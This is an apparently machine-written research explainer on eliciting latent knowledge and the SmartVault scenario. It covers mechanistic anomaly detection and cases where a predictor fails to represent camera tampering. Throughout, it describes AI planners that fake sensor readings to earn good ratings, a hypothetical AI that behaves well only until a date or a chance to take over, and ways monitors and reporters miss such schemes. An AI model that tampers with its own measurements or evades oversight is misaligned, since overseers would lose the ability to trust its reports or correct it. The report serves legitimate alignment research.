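# Tampering that a predictive model does not itself represent

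## A guarded diamond, a model that predicts the cameras, and how tampering might be read off the model

In AI safety, sensor tampering is any interference that makes an observation look as if all is well when it is not. A burglar who loops old footage into a security monitor is tampering with a sensor, and so is an AI system that meets its target by altering the instrument that measures the target. This matters because people judge AI systems largely by measurements such as images, logs and test results, and studying a false measurement more carefully does not correct it.

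One family of proposals involves searching inside the AI for evidence of tampering. To predict what a camera will show, a model may have to represent what causes the camera to show it. If the cause is tampering, the model's computation should reflect that, and a suitable tool might detect it. These proposals depend on the model representing the tampering, but an outsider could fake the observations in a way that doesn't change anything the model computes. This report calls such tampering unrepresented.

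### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents the problem through a toy scenario. ARC works on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the scenario, a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, along with many sensors and actuators that, in the right combination, can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the actuators, so an AI operates them.

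The AI has a predictor and a planner. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The planner searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video this model rates highly.

The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan for it to work, but that is also its weakness. A plan that traps the robber at the door yields a video of a diamond on a pedestal, and so does one that swaps in a fake diamond or puts a photograph in front of the camera. Because the ratings depend only on the video, the search does not penalize faking, and the planner may well select a plan that does this if it is the easier way to get a good video.

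The owner could install more cameras, and perhaps point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. It may stop working once the system's plans become sophisticated enough, and they think it is dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it.

They would rather get the information from the predictor. They argue that if it correctly predicts the picture from a tampered camera, it must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have got the picture right once the camera stopped showing the room. This knowledge is latent, meaning that the model's computation contains it but the ordinary output, a video, does not show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report its latent knowledge truthfully. The reporter is the part trained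 to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal computation. If its answers were truthful, the owner could reject every plan that gets a "no" without learning how the trick would have worked.

Training the reporter is difficult because people can only supply answers in cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right, but they disagree when the video is a convincing fake, because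 the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. Training may produce either one, and it will favour the simulator where the human answers contain mistakes, because the simulator reproduces them.

### Asking whether the reason is the normal one

A year later, Paul Christiano described a different approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It starts from a trusted set of examples, believed free of tampering, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does stay there. On these examples, the predictor outputs a very particular pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, several cameras show consistent views, and the object looks the same from one frame to the next.

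One explanation for why the model predicts this pattern is that people trained it to match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation and sets it aside, because anyone who has the weights (the numbers that fix what the network computes) should be able to explain the model's behaviour without mentioning its history. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of how these weights, run on these inputs, produce this pattern. For a crude predictor, it might be short. Perhaps the model treats objects as permanent, and a diamond is one of its objects. For a predictor with a detailed model of physics, it would be a long account of atoms and light. Either way, this explanation is the normal reason for a safe-looking prediction. In mechanistic anomaly detection, when the predictor again forecasts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, an overseer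 checks whether the normal reason still accounts for the forecast and flags the case if it doesn't.

In Christiano's example, the normal reason that each video frame resembles the last is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then replaces the diamond with a fake so quickly that the whole swap falls between two frames. The image does not change, but the normal explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The frames match because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The explanation would fail even if the replica were correct down to the last atom. A diamond's atoms ordinarily keep their arrangement because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement as it was. Tampering with the camera breaks a different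 part of the explanation, since the camera no longer receives light from the diamond. Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason.

The explanation concerns the predictor's computation, even though the example reads like a description of a vault. The atoms in the explanation are atoms as the predictor models them. The swap shows up as an anomaly because the predictor computed a swap while making its forecast.

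Mechanistic anomaly detection also differs from the older practice of looking for unusual inputs. Mark Xu, who wrote the SmartVault scenario with two others, explained the difference in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A factory can catch unusual widgets by measuring them and refusing to sell any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. ARC wanted to catch unusual reasoning, which depends on how the model handles an input. Suppose a model has learned to add, and someone gives it two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is unusual, but the model adds the numbers by the same method as before, so there is no anomaly to flag.

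A model can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way. Filan and Xu discussed an AI that checks the date each morning and behaves well as long as it is earlier than day 50. Its developers trained it only up to day 40. Day 50 looks like any other day, but the date check gives a different result for the first time. The explanation of the AI's good behaviour relied on that result never changing, so day 50 should be flagged.

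Christiano's general formulation covers both cases. Let *f* measure some property of the model's output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[*f*] be the average of *f* over the trusted set. For a new input *x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*) − E[*f*] comes from the normal reasons and how much comes from something new.

It is far from clear whether anyone can draw this line in the right place. Filan worried that a helpful AI in a new situation, such as inventing a drug or dealing with an unexpected coup, may also have to reason in ways it never needed before. Overseers who describe its reasoning in fine detail will get false alarms, but if they describe it coarsely enough to cover the new drug, "play nice until a takeover would succeed" may count as the same reasoning before and during the takeover. Xu accepted this objection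 as valid and close to the central problem.

The scheme also needs a precise definition of explanation, and ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument. A heuristic argument estimates how a computation behaves by combining plausible assumptions about its parts, for example that two quantities are independent when nobody has pointed out a connection between them. It is not a proof, and a further argument can overturn it.

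### Where the research stands

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists the three steps of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan in those years: make the notion of explanation precise, find explanations for the model behaviours that matter, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a given explanation. ARC was hopeful about the first and third steps and saw the second as the main technical risk. Four years later, that risk now dominates the programme.

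In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a narrower goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to learn how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. ARC wants to do better by analysing the weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports an early success, a method that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, without running it. For wide networks the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, but the networks are untrained and have random weights. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which would extend it to trained networks, to be much harder.

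Mechanistic anomaly detection has become a lower priority for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by ARC researcher Mike Winer from June 2026, lists five ingredients of ARC's approach. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the only one marked optional, and it is "mostly on the back burner". Winer writes that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for one, though many colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano, who came back in 2026 to lead the organisation, sets similar priorities in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explaining a regularity will help developers train models on what causes it, but says ARC has not spent much time on the idea lately because the bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching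 its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

The most detailed criticism of the agenda comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. ARC supported the writing of the critique, and Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended it to readers. One of the objections in Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) concerns facts that have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model simply has to learn from its data that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and an explanation of the model's behaviour must be allowed to take such facts as given. But it is then unclear what prevents the explanation from also taking as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, which could hide deception.

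A researcher who had returned to ARC answered in 2026, in a comment on Matolcsi's post. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens within a pure computation and to accept regularities without explanation only in data from outside. Among those it would prefer the simplest, and "this model always behaves nicely" is not simple, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than ARC's in 2025 and easier to refute, but it is largely untested, and the researcher concedes that the treatment of outside data is not ARC's main focus at present. The problem of sensor tampering begins with outside data, because it is a regularity in such data that a camera wired to a room shows the room. A model can learn this regularity from past data, but nobody can establish from the model's weights that it still holds.

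### A theft that the model does not compute

In the swap, the theft was part of the predictor's own computation. In the original SmartVault story, the planner's actions caused the tampering, and the predictor received those actions as input. We can now consider a case with neither feature.

One evening the sensor readings are ordinary, and the planner selects an ordinary plan to lock the doors and leave the lights on. The predictor computes, as it has on every trusted night, that the diamond will rest on its pedestal and reflect light into the lens, and it outputs a video of a diamond. Outside the building, a third party, neither the AI nor one of its overseers, has spliced into the camera cable and is feeding the monitor a recording of an undisturbed room while an accomplice takes the diamond. Nothing in the readings, the plan or the model's training indicated that this would happen.

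The video matches the prediction, even though the diamond has been stolen. If the owner had asked a perfect direct translator beforehand whether the diamond would still be there in the morning, the answer would have been yes, because the predictor's computation represents it as still there. An overseer who checked the prediction against the normal reason would have found that the normal reason fully explains it. The predictor got the video right and the diamond's location wrong through exactly the same process it uses on a night when nobody steals anything.

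## What it takes for a model to represent an event

On the night of the cable splice, the predictor forecast the right video without computing anything about the splice. To define what was missing, let T be whether tampering occurs, X the predictor's input (the past readings and the planned action), and Y the video it forecasts. Let H be the predictor's activations, which are all the intermediate numbers it computes between X and Y. H depends only on X, and Y depends only on H.

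A predictor represents a certain kind of tampering if its activations follow a different distribution on nights with that tampering than on nights without it. If the distributions are the same, nothing the model computes depends on whether the tampering occurs, so the tampering is unrepresented. The tampering doesn't have to cause the difference in activations, because the predictor usually runs before the tampering happens. A theft at midnight cannot cause activations at nine in the evening, but a plan or clue already present at nine can connect the two.

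Taken strictly, this definition counts even a very weak trace of an event as a representation of it. If thieves prefer weekends and the date is among the inputs, the activations will differ slightly between nights with a splice and nights without one. But if a weekend only raises the chance of a splice from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, nobody could use the date to pick out the night of the theft. Wholly unrepresented tampering is therefore an idealisation, and real cases come close to it when knowing the activations barely changes the estimated odds of tampering.

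### Where the trace of a theft can end

The readings and the plan in the model's input are the same as they would have been if the thief had not spliced the cable.

Suppose instead that the thief tests the splice the evening before, and the video flickers for a minute, with some pixels slightly too bright and their neighbours too dark by the same amount. The predictor's first step replaces each small block of pixels with its average, which removes the flicker completely. The input contained a trace of the test, but the later steps run as they would have without it.

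A trace can also be idle, meaning that it changes the predictor's activations but not its forecast. Suppose the inputs include the building's door log, which shows that a maintenance badge opened the cable cupboard at 18:40. The predictor encodes every door event because some of them mean that a person will soon walk past the camera. This log entry changes some activations, but the predictor forecasts the same undisturbed diamond with or without it.

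Finally, suppose the AI's own plan is to slide a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The predictor forecasts a diamond because it computes that the photograph will fill the frame. If the plan were to stop the photograph halfway, the forecast would change, so the predictor uses the trace in this case.

The table shows which detectors have the evidence they need in each case. A "yes" doesn't mean that anyone has built a working detector.

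| Trace of the tampering | Detector that reads raw inputs | Detector that reads activations | Detector that tests reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Discarded | Yes | No | No |
| Idle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Used | Yes, if it can work out what the plan does | Yes | Yes |

A test of reasons misses the idle trace because the normal reason accounts for the model's whole forecast of a safe diamond, and the cupboard entry plays no part in it. A detector that reads raw inputs has a different difficulty with the photograph, because it receives the plan as a list of actuator commands and has to predict their effects to recognize them as tampering, which is the predictor's job. Only the splice and the flicker count as unrepresented, and someone who looks at the video itself could detect the flicker.

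A recent theorem implies that discarded traces are rarer than they may seem. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard language model almost surely gives two different prompts different internal states at the last token. The distance between the two states is a very smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. They showed that it is not zero everywhere by giving an example of weights for which it is nonzero. Random initial weights therefore avoid the small set with probability one, and they proved that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that shared a state, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the states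 at one layer.

If the door log reaches such a model as text, the cupboard entry leaves some mark on the activations, even if the model never uses it. That may not help much in practice. The mark could be so faint or scrambled that the only way to read it is to reconstruct the prompt, which is no more useful than reading the log. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and it doesn't apply to anything that a system removes before the text reaches the model. If the input contains no trace of the event, the theorem doesn't help, because two nights with the same prompt produce the same activations.

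### Information a probe can find and information the model uses

In real networks, it is hard to tell idle traces from used ones. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact off the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) therefore gives each layer of a language model two scores. The score for decodable information measures how much better a probe predicts the correct next token with access to the layer than without it. The score for used information measures how much information about that token the model's own final readout extracts from the layer.

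A probe can recover information from a model's layers even when that information explains very little of the variation in them. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports two examples from speech models adapted to a single task. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still recover which speech sounds were present, though those sounds explained a negligible share of the variation. The same was true of speaker identity in a model tuned to transcribe speech. In both models, the new task hardly needed the information that the probe recovered.

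A trace is not necessarily idle when a probe is right and the model is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer found the correct answer 73.9% of the time on trials where the model had just given a wrong one, and interprets this as information "present but not used". *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows with a small example why that conclusion doesn't follow. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the model's final state equal Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the model is wrong whenever Z is 1, although a probe on the state is right every time. No information about Z is lost on the way to the output, because answer 1's score also reveals it.

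They then looked for such a loss in Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. The model read a list of pairings, such as which task belongs to which name, and had to recall one of them. On 193 errors by a late checkpoint, a decoder given the final state found the right answer 14.0% of the time, and one given only the model's scores for the candidate answers found it 18.1% of the time. In this small test, they found no evidence that the scores had lost information from the final state.

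For the vault, this means that "used" has to refer to a particular feature of the forecast. The cupboard entry might slightly change the shade of a few pixels, enough for a decoder to recover it from the video, while every viewer still sees a safe diamond. The owner cares whether the entry affects how safe the diamond looks. If it doesn't, the trace is unused for the owner's purposes, even if it changes some pixels.

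A trace that the model doesn't use may still be worth finding. At the last Pythia checkpoint, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the answer that the probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The result shows that information found by a probe can be used to correct a model's errors, though, as they point out, it doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on the same direction in its activations.

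Probes can also mislead by detecting something that only accompanies the fact of interest. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) guards against this with a strict test of what a language model encodes about cause and effect. The probe must give the right answer on one example and the opposite answer on a matched example that differs only in causal direction, and control probes must do no better than chance on both. A probe for tampering could be tested the same way, with pairs of nights that differ only in whether a thief is at work. No probe could pass this test for the cable splice, because the two nights in each pair give the predictor the same input and any probe would therefore return the same answer for both.

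### The ELK report's criteria for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would be strong evidence that a model gave answer A while knowing that answer A′ was better. They say none of the seven is a necessary condition, and they do not define knowledge formally. For the splice, the question would be "Is the monitor showing a recording?", with "no" as A and "yes" as A′.

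The first four features cause little trouble. The question must be unambiguously about something in the real world, which the list labels Z, and the two answers must be very different. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must understand how people use the relevant words well enough to answer correctly when people can judge the answer themselves and training rewards correct answers. All four could hold for a predictor that has learned a great deal about camera fraud but has no sign of the splice.

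The fifth feature is that Z matters to the loss, the penalty that training assigns to bad forecasts. Z matters in general because a monitor that plays a recording can show anything. It matters much less on this night because the thief chose a recording that looks just like the undisturbed room.

The last two conditions matter most. Some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation must lower the loss. The splice fails this condition by definition, because nothing in the activations is correlated with it. On this particular input, that same feature must also make the model do significantly better in the actual world than it would in some counterfactual where A was the better answer.

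The result of this last comparison depends on which counterfactual we use. If the thief had stayed at home, the camera would have shown the diamond, the predictor would have forecast it, and the loss would have been the same. If the thief had taken the diamond without faking the video, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the loss would have been much higher. The recording does lower the loss compared with this second case, but that is due to the thief's choice of footage. No feature of the predictor's computation tracks the splice, so the criterion fails either way. The photograph in front of the lens meets both criteria, because the predictor computes that the photograph will be there and would have made a bad forecast if the photograph had jammed.

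The result is slightly different if the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The predictor has a feature that correlates with the diamond's location, and that feature lowers its loss on ordinary nights. On the night of the splice, however, the feature has the wrong value. If the feature had been right and the predictor had still treated the camera as working, it would have predicted an empty pedestal and scored worse.

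Christiano has also linked what a model knows to the reasons for its predictions. Ramana Kumar, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's account of mechanistic anomaly detection, objected that the approach seemed true by definition, since on this account a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe cannot be predicting a safe one for the usual reason. Christiano replied that the approach rests on a claim that could be false, namely that a model is unaware of anything odd about a new input as long as all the small heuristic arguments that explain its behaviour in training still hold there. A case where a model clearly knows about the difference between two mechanisms, but no heuristic argument separates them, would refute this claim.

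The cupboard entry tests the claim. A probe can read the entry off the activations, yet every argument that explains the forecast still applies, so on Christiano's account the predictor doesn't know that anything is wrong. This seems right if knowing means connecting the entry with a theft. But an owner who just wants to hear about the cupboard needs more than a test of whether those arguments still apply.

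### Standards for belief

Philosophers have asked a similar question about belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires that the tags be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset. In earlier work, probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added. Coherence requires that the tags fit together logically and survive rephrasing. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the tags work across subjects,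 so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. Use requires that the model rely on the tags to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the tags and checking whether performance suffers.

The use criterion serves much the same purpose as the last two criteria in the ELK report, since all of them exclude traces that the model doesn't use. The ELK report has no counterpart to uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons, since people can do little with beliefs that the model stores differently for every subject. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues say a solution must handle the hard case, where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. A representation of tampering scattered across the network might hardly count as a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, but it would still be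 knowledge worth eliciting by the ELK report's.

Requiring the predictor's beliefs to be accurate or reasonable would not protect the owner on the night of the splice. Suppose the predictor's representation of the diamond meets all four requirements, and a probe reads it perfectly. The probe still reports that the diamond is on its pedestal. *Are language models rational?* (2024) takes truth to be the standard of correctness for belief, so this false belief is defective, even though the evidence supports it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones. They noted that whoever controls a model's evidence can act as a Cartesian demon, Descartes's imaginary deceiver, and trick it into terrible beliefs. The thief at the cable does this, leaving the predictor with a false belief about the diamond and no information about the deception. Herrmann and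 Levinstein chose accuracy mainly because it is easier to test and does more to explain a model's success. But they require accuracy over a suitable set of questions, so a representation can meet the requirement and still be wrong about a particular night.

### Tampering that is represented but hard to recognise

Some tampering looks unrepresented because people have no concept for it. Suppose a thief uses a physical effect unknown to science to make the lens produce an image of a diamond, and the predictor has learned the effect and uses it in its forecast. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a reporter to explain such things. In one of their examples, tiny machines have replaced part of Bob's brain. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", the reporter may attribute the answer to randomness, because people had no better explanation for such a choice anyway. If she asks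 for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", the reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he learned it in school. Similarly, the reporter may say that the image of the diamond appears for reasons beyond human understanding, but not that it appears because the diamond is there. A test of reasons could flag the case without translating the effect into human concepts, since the normal explanation no longer accounts for the forecast.

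Kumar worried about a harder version, in which the predictor's concept of a lasting object is so alien that the normal explanation still applies after the diamond is gone. Christiano couldn't see how this would happen and asked for a concrete example. He was much less worried about models that are simply wrong, because developers can train them on the new data. With the splice, the normal explanation also applies after the diamond is gone, though not because of the kind of alien concept Kumar had in mind. Christiano's remedy doesn't help here, because the predictor is wrong about the diamond but predicts the video correctly, which leaves no error in the video to train on.

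Tampering might also shape the forecast in a way that nobody can test for efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with prime numbers. The Fermat test checks a whole number n by raising a smaller number a to the power n and dividing the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Primes pass for every choice of a. Most composite numbers soon fail, but a few, known as Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

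A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. The prime 563 meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is 563 and 562 divides itself. The number 561 meets it because its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. This is enough for 561 to pass. If 17 does not divide a, then a¹⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 17. Since 560 is 35 × 16, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If 17 does divide a, both remainders are 0. The same argument works for 3 and 11, so all three primes divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and therefore 561 does too.

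In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a forecast that looks good, being prime corresponds to a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. Suppose someone uses the test to search for a prime with a property that is rare among primes and common among composites. The search may well return a Carmichael number instead, because Carmichael numbers also pass the test.

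The Rabin–Miller test is stronger than the Fermat test because it keeps halving the exponent. With a = 2 and n = 561, 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, and so does 2²⁸⁰, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1 (that is, 560), so 561 must be composite. The worry is that training might find the equivalent of the Fermat test while nobody can find the equivalent of Rabin–Miller. ARC knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to tell them apart, but still gave only about a 20% chance that some general principle excluding such functions is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

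In one sense, such a predictor "doesn't know" whether it is forecasting a real diamond or a fake, but ARC cautions against excusing the failure with such a vague word. The definition in terms of activations avoids this vagueness. The factors of 561 are fixed by the number itself and determine the result of every step of the test, so anyone with enough computing time could factor it and find out whether it is prime. The analogy would fit the cable splice if someone tested 563, correctly found that it is prime, and a stranger then swapped it for another number, since no further work on 563 would reveal the swap.

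The predictor can recognise other tampering only after it has happened. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that produces two accounts of events. For the foresight account, it uses the earlier video and the planned action to estimate what is likely to happen. For the hindsight account, it also uses the later video to estimate what probably did happen. Training penalises differences between the two, and the reporter learns to answer questions from the hindsight account. But when the planner is choosing an action, the later video doesn't exist yet, so only the foresight account is available.

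Suppose the thief's recording dates from a dry night, and tonight the vault's microphone picks up heavy rain while the window in the picture stays dry. The foresight account contained nothing about a splice. When forming the hindsight account, a good enough predictor might conclude from the mismatch that the video is a recording. That comes too late to change the plan, but the owner can still call the police. The later video is a new input, but as with any other input, the predictor may discard its clues or keep them without using them. A thief who checks the weather first will also leave no mismatch.

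## Does predicting a faked picture correctly require knowing that it is faked?

Eliciting latent knowledge builds on an argument by Christiano and colleagues that a predictor must know about camera tampering if it correctly forecasts the tampered camera's video. The cable splice is a counterexample, because the predictor correctly forecast the video that night without knowing about the tampering. Yet the argument seems right when the AI slides a photograph in front of its own lens, so it must depend on a condition that the splice does not meet.

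### The assumption in the argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The predictor correctly forecasts the video from a camera that someone has tampered with.
2. Because of the tampering, the video no longer depends on what is in the room.
3. A predictor that took the camera to be working would therefore have forecast a different video.
4. So the predictor did not take the camera to be working, and its computation must reflect the tampering.

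The mistake is in the third step. The faked video does differ from what a working camera would have shown, which is an empty pedestal. But a predictor that models the camera as working forecasts the video based on its prediction of what happens to the diamond. On the night of the splice, it did not predict the theft, so it forecast a video showing the diamond. This matched the faked video because the predictor's errors about the diamond and the camera cancelled out.

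Now suppose the AI itself plans to throw the diamond away and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The predictor receives this plan and computes that the pedestal will be empty. If it did not account for the photograph, it would wrongly predict a picture of an empty pedestal. In this case, a correct prediction does require information about the tampering.

The ELK report also states the argument for a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. If this predictor forecasts a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the probabilities it infers. That is true, but "because" already assumes that the tampering contributed to the forecast, and a correct forecast doesn't show that it did.

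In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe a person who hacks into the camera through a software flaw, and a predictor that correctly forecasts that everything will look fine. They conclude from this that the predictor must have identified the flaw, though they add that they are skipping some subtleties. The conclusion follows if the predictor represented some other event that a working camera would have shown, such as a theft. If it represented neither the theft nor the hack, it would have forecast a normal video anyway.

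A predictor that expects a working camera can predict a faked picture correctly without knowing that it is faked, because it predicts the normal picture by default and the thief makes the fake match it. Another passage in the report therefore doesn't rescue the argument. Christiano and colleagues point out there that a faked video could show almost anything, and that it looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it so. A predictor needs to know something about that work only if it expects a fake.

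The same assumption appears in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the 197 proposals submitted for the prize. Some of the proposals compare two worlds with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, whereas a direct translator's answers are supposed to differ, so these proposals suggest rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC objects that a reporter could earn this reward by picking at random among the worlds that fit the video. A more basic difficulty is that the translator reads the predictor's activations, so it can only tell the worlds apart if those activations differ.

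### A thief who copies the real diamond

The predictor can also predict the video correctly without representing anything about the theft. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera. He asks whether the owner could tell from the predictor that the screen is coming.

Wentworth begins with a thief who knows little about the diamond and has never noticed a tiny imperfection in it. The earlier video shows the imperfection, but the faked picture on the screen won't. A predictor that correctly predicts this picture will forecast a diamond without the imperfection, and the owner can detect the change by comparing the forecast with the earlier video.

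A better-informed thief could use the real diamond to generate the picture on the screen. The video may then have exactly the same distribution whether the plan lets the thief take the diamond or keeps it safe. Wentworth points out that the predictor may not calculate whether the thief takes the diamond, because it can forecast the video without that information.

A little algebra shows why. For a given plan, let *q* be the probability that the predictor assigns to the theft. Let *R* be the distribution of videos if the diamond stays, and *F* the distribution if the thief takes it and puts up the screen. The forecast is a mixture of the two:

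forecast = (1 − *q*)*R* + *qF*

If the fake lacks the imperfection, *F* differs from *R* and the forecast depends on *q*. Suppose the plan leads to a theft half the time and the imperfection is always visible on the real diamond. The log loss, a common training penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. On this detail, a predictor with *q* = 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 and one with *q* = 0.01 has an average of 2.31, so training will push *q* towards the right value.

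If the thief copies the diamond perfectly, *F* equals *R*, so the forecast is *R* for any value of *q*. A predictor that gets *q* right has the same loss as one that gets it badly wrong or never computes it.

Wentworth's predictor may therefore not represent what happens to the diamond, whereas the predictor on the night of the splice represented it incorrectly. Wentworth's predictor may still represent facts relevant to the theft. If the plan leaves a door unlocked, for example, the activations may well encode the command to the door, and the owner could learn about it by asking. The encoded command doesn't affect the forecast, which would be the same with the door locked, and the predictor hasn't computed that the unlocked door will let the thief in. Wentworth expects the problem to be solvable in principle, at least if the thief cannot run the predictor, but the solution would involve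 extracting the predictor's model of the world and using it to do the missing calculation.

### Whether an earlier reading must give the thief away

A commenter on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* objected that the readings in the two cases are not identical. The video after the tampering can match, but some earlier reading must have led the predictor to expect the thief. On this view, the predictor relies on signs that people don't know to look for, which is the ordinary problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

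This reply works if the input contains a sign of the thief and the predictor has learned what the sign means. The splice fails the first requirement because nothing in the readings or the plan pointed to it. Wentworth's thief may leave signs, but if thieves never affect the video, interpreting those signs doesn't help the predictor in training.

Most real thieves are imperfect, so their tampering would often show on the video. The Alignment Research Center describes a robber who tries to put up a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up entirely between two frames. The video shows the screen going up on the first nine attempts, so a good predictor has to predict it. On the tenth, the predictor could ignore the screen and still get the video right, but if it has learned to keep track of screens, it will probably keep track of this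 one too. The commenter's reply is convincing here, but the evidence that the predictor keeps track of the tenth screen comes from the nine attempts in which the screen was visible, not from the correct forecast on the tenth.

The Alignment Research Center has proposed an experiment with a similar structure, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Two sensors each watch one cell, 50 cells apart along a diagonal. In the training data, whenever the second sensor lights up 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled from one to the other. In the test cases, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart, so the readings look like those from one glider. A predictor that handles gliders in general still has to follow both, because two gliders with different timing would produce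 different readings.

ARC adds that the model would probably need to predict other things, such as the full state of the grid, to learn how the grid behaves. ARC thus concedes that, in practice, predicting a few sensors may not be enough to make a model compute what produces their readings. If the model must also predict the grid's state, it will make visible errors when it ignores the second glider.

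### A predictor that stops tracking the diamond

A predictor may also know about the tampering but lose track of the diamond. Adam Shimi's *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, Wentworth and Rob Miles, raises this possibility by considering plans that take the AI "into the matrix". Such a plan tampers with every sensor in a way that the sensors cannot detect, then feeds them exactly what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. After that, anything may happen in the vault as long as it doesn't undo the tampering, so some of these plans end with the diamond on its pedestal and others with a thief carrying it off.

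A predictor that modeled both the vault and the feed would now track two diamonds, the physical one and the simulated one. A simpler predictor could track only the simulated diamond, because the physical one can no longer affect the video. It can use its existing diamond variable for this, because the simulated diamond behaves just as the physical one would have if the AI had done nothing. Its forecasts are still perfect with this one variable.

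The owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault. A direct translator looks up the diamond variable and answers "yes" for every one of these plans, including those in which the thief takes the diamond. The predictor has stopped representing the physical diamond, but the translator reads the variable as if it still stood for that diamond. The answer may therefore be false even though the predictor isn't exactly mistaken. A more careful translator might detect the switch and answer "unknown", which would be honest, but the owner still wouldn't know where the diamond is.

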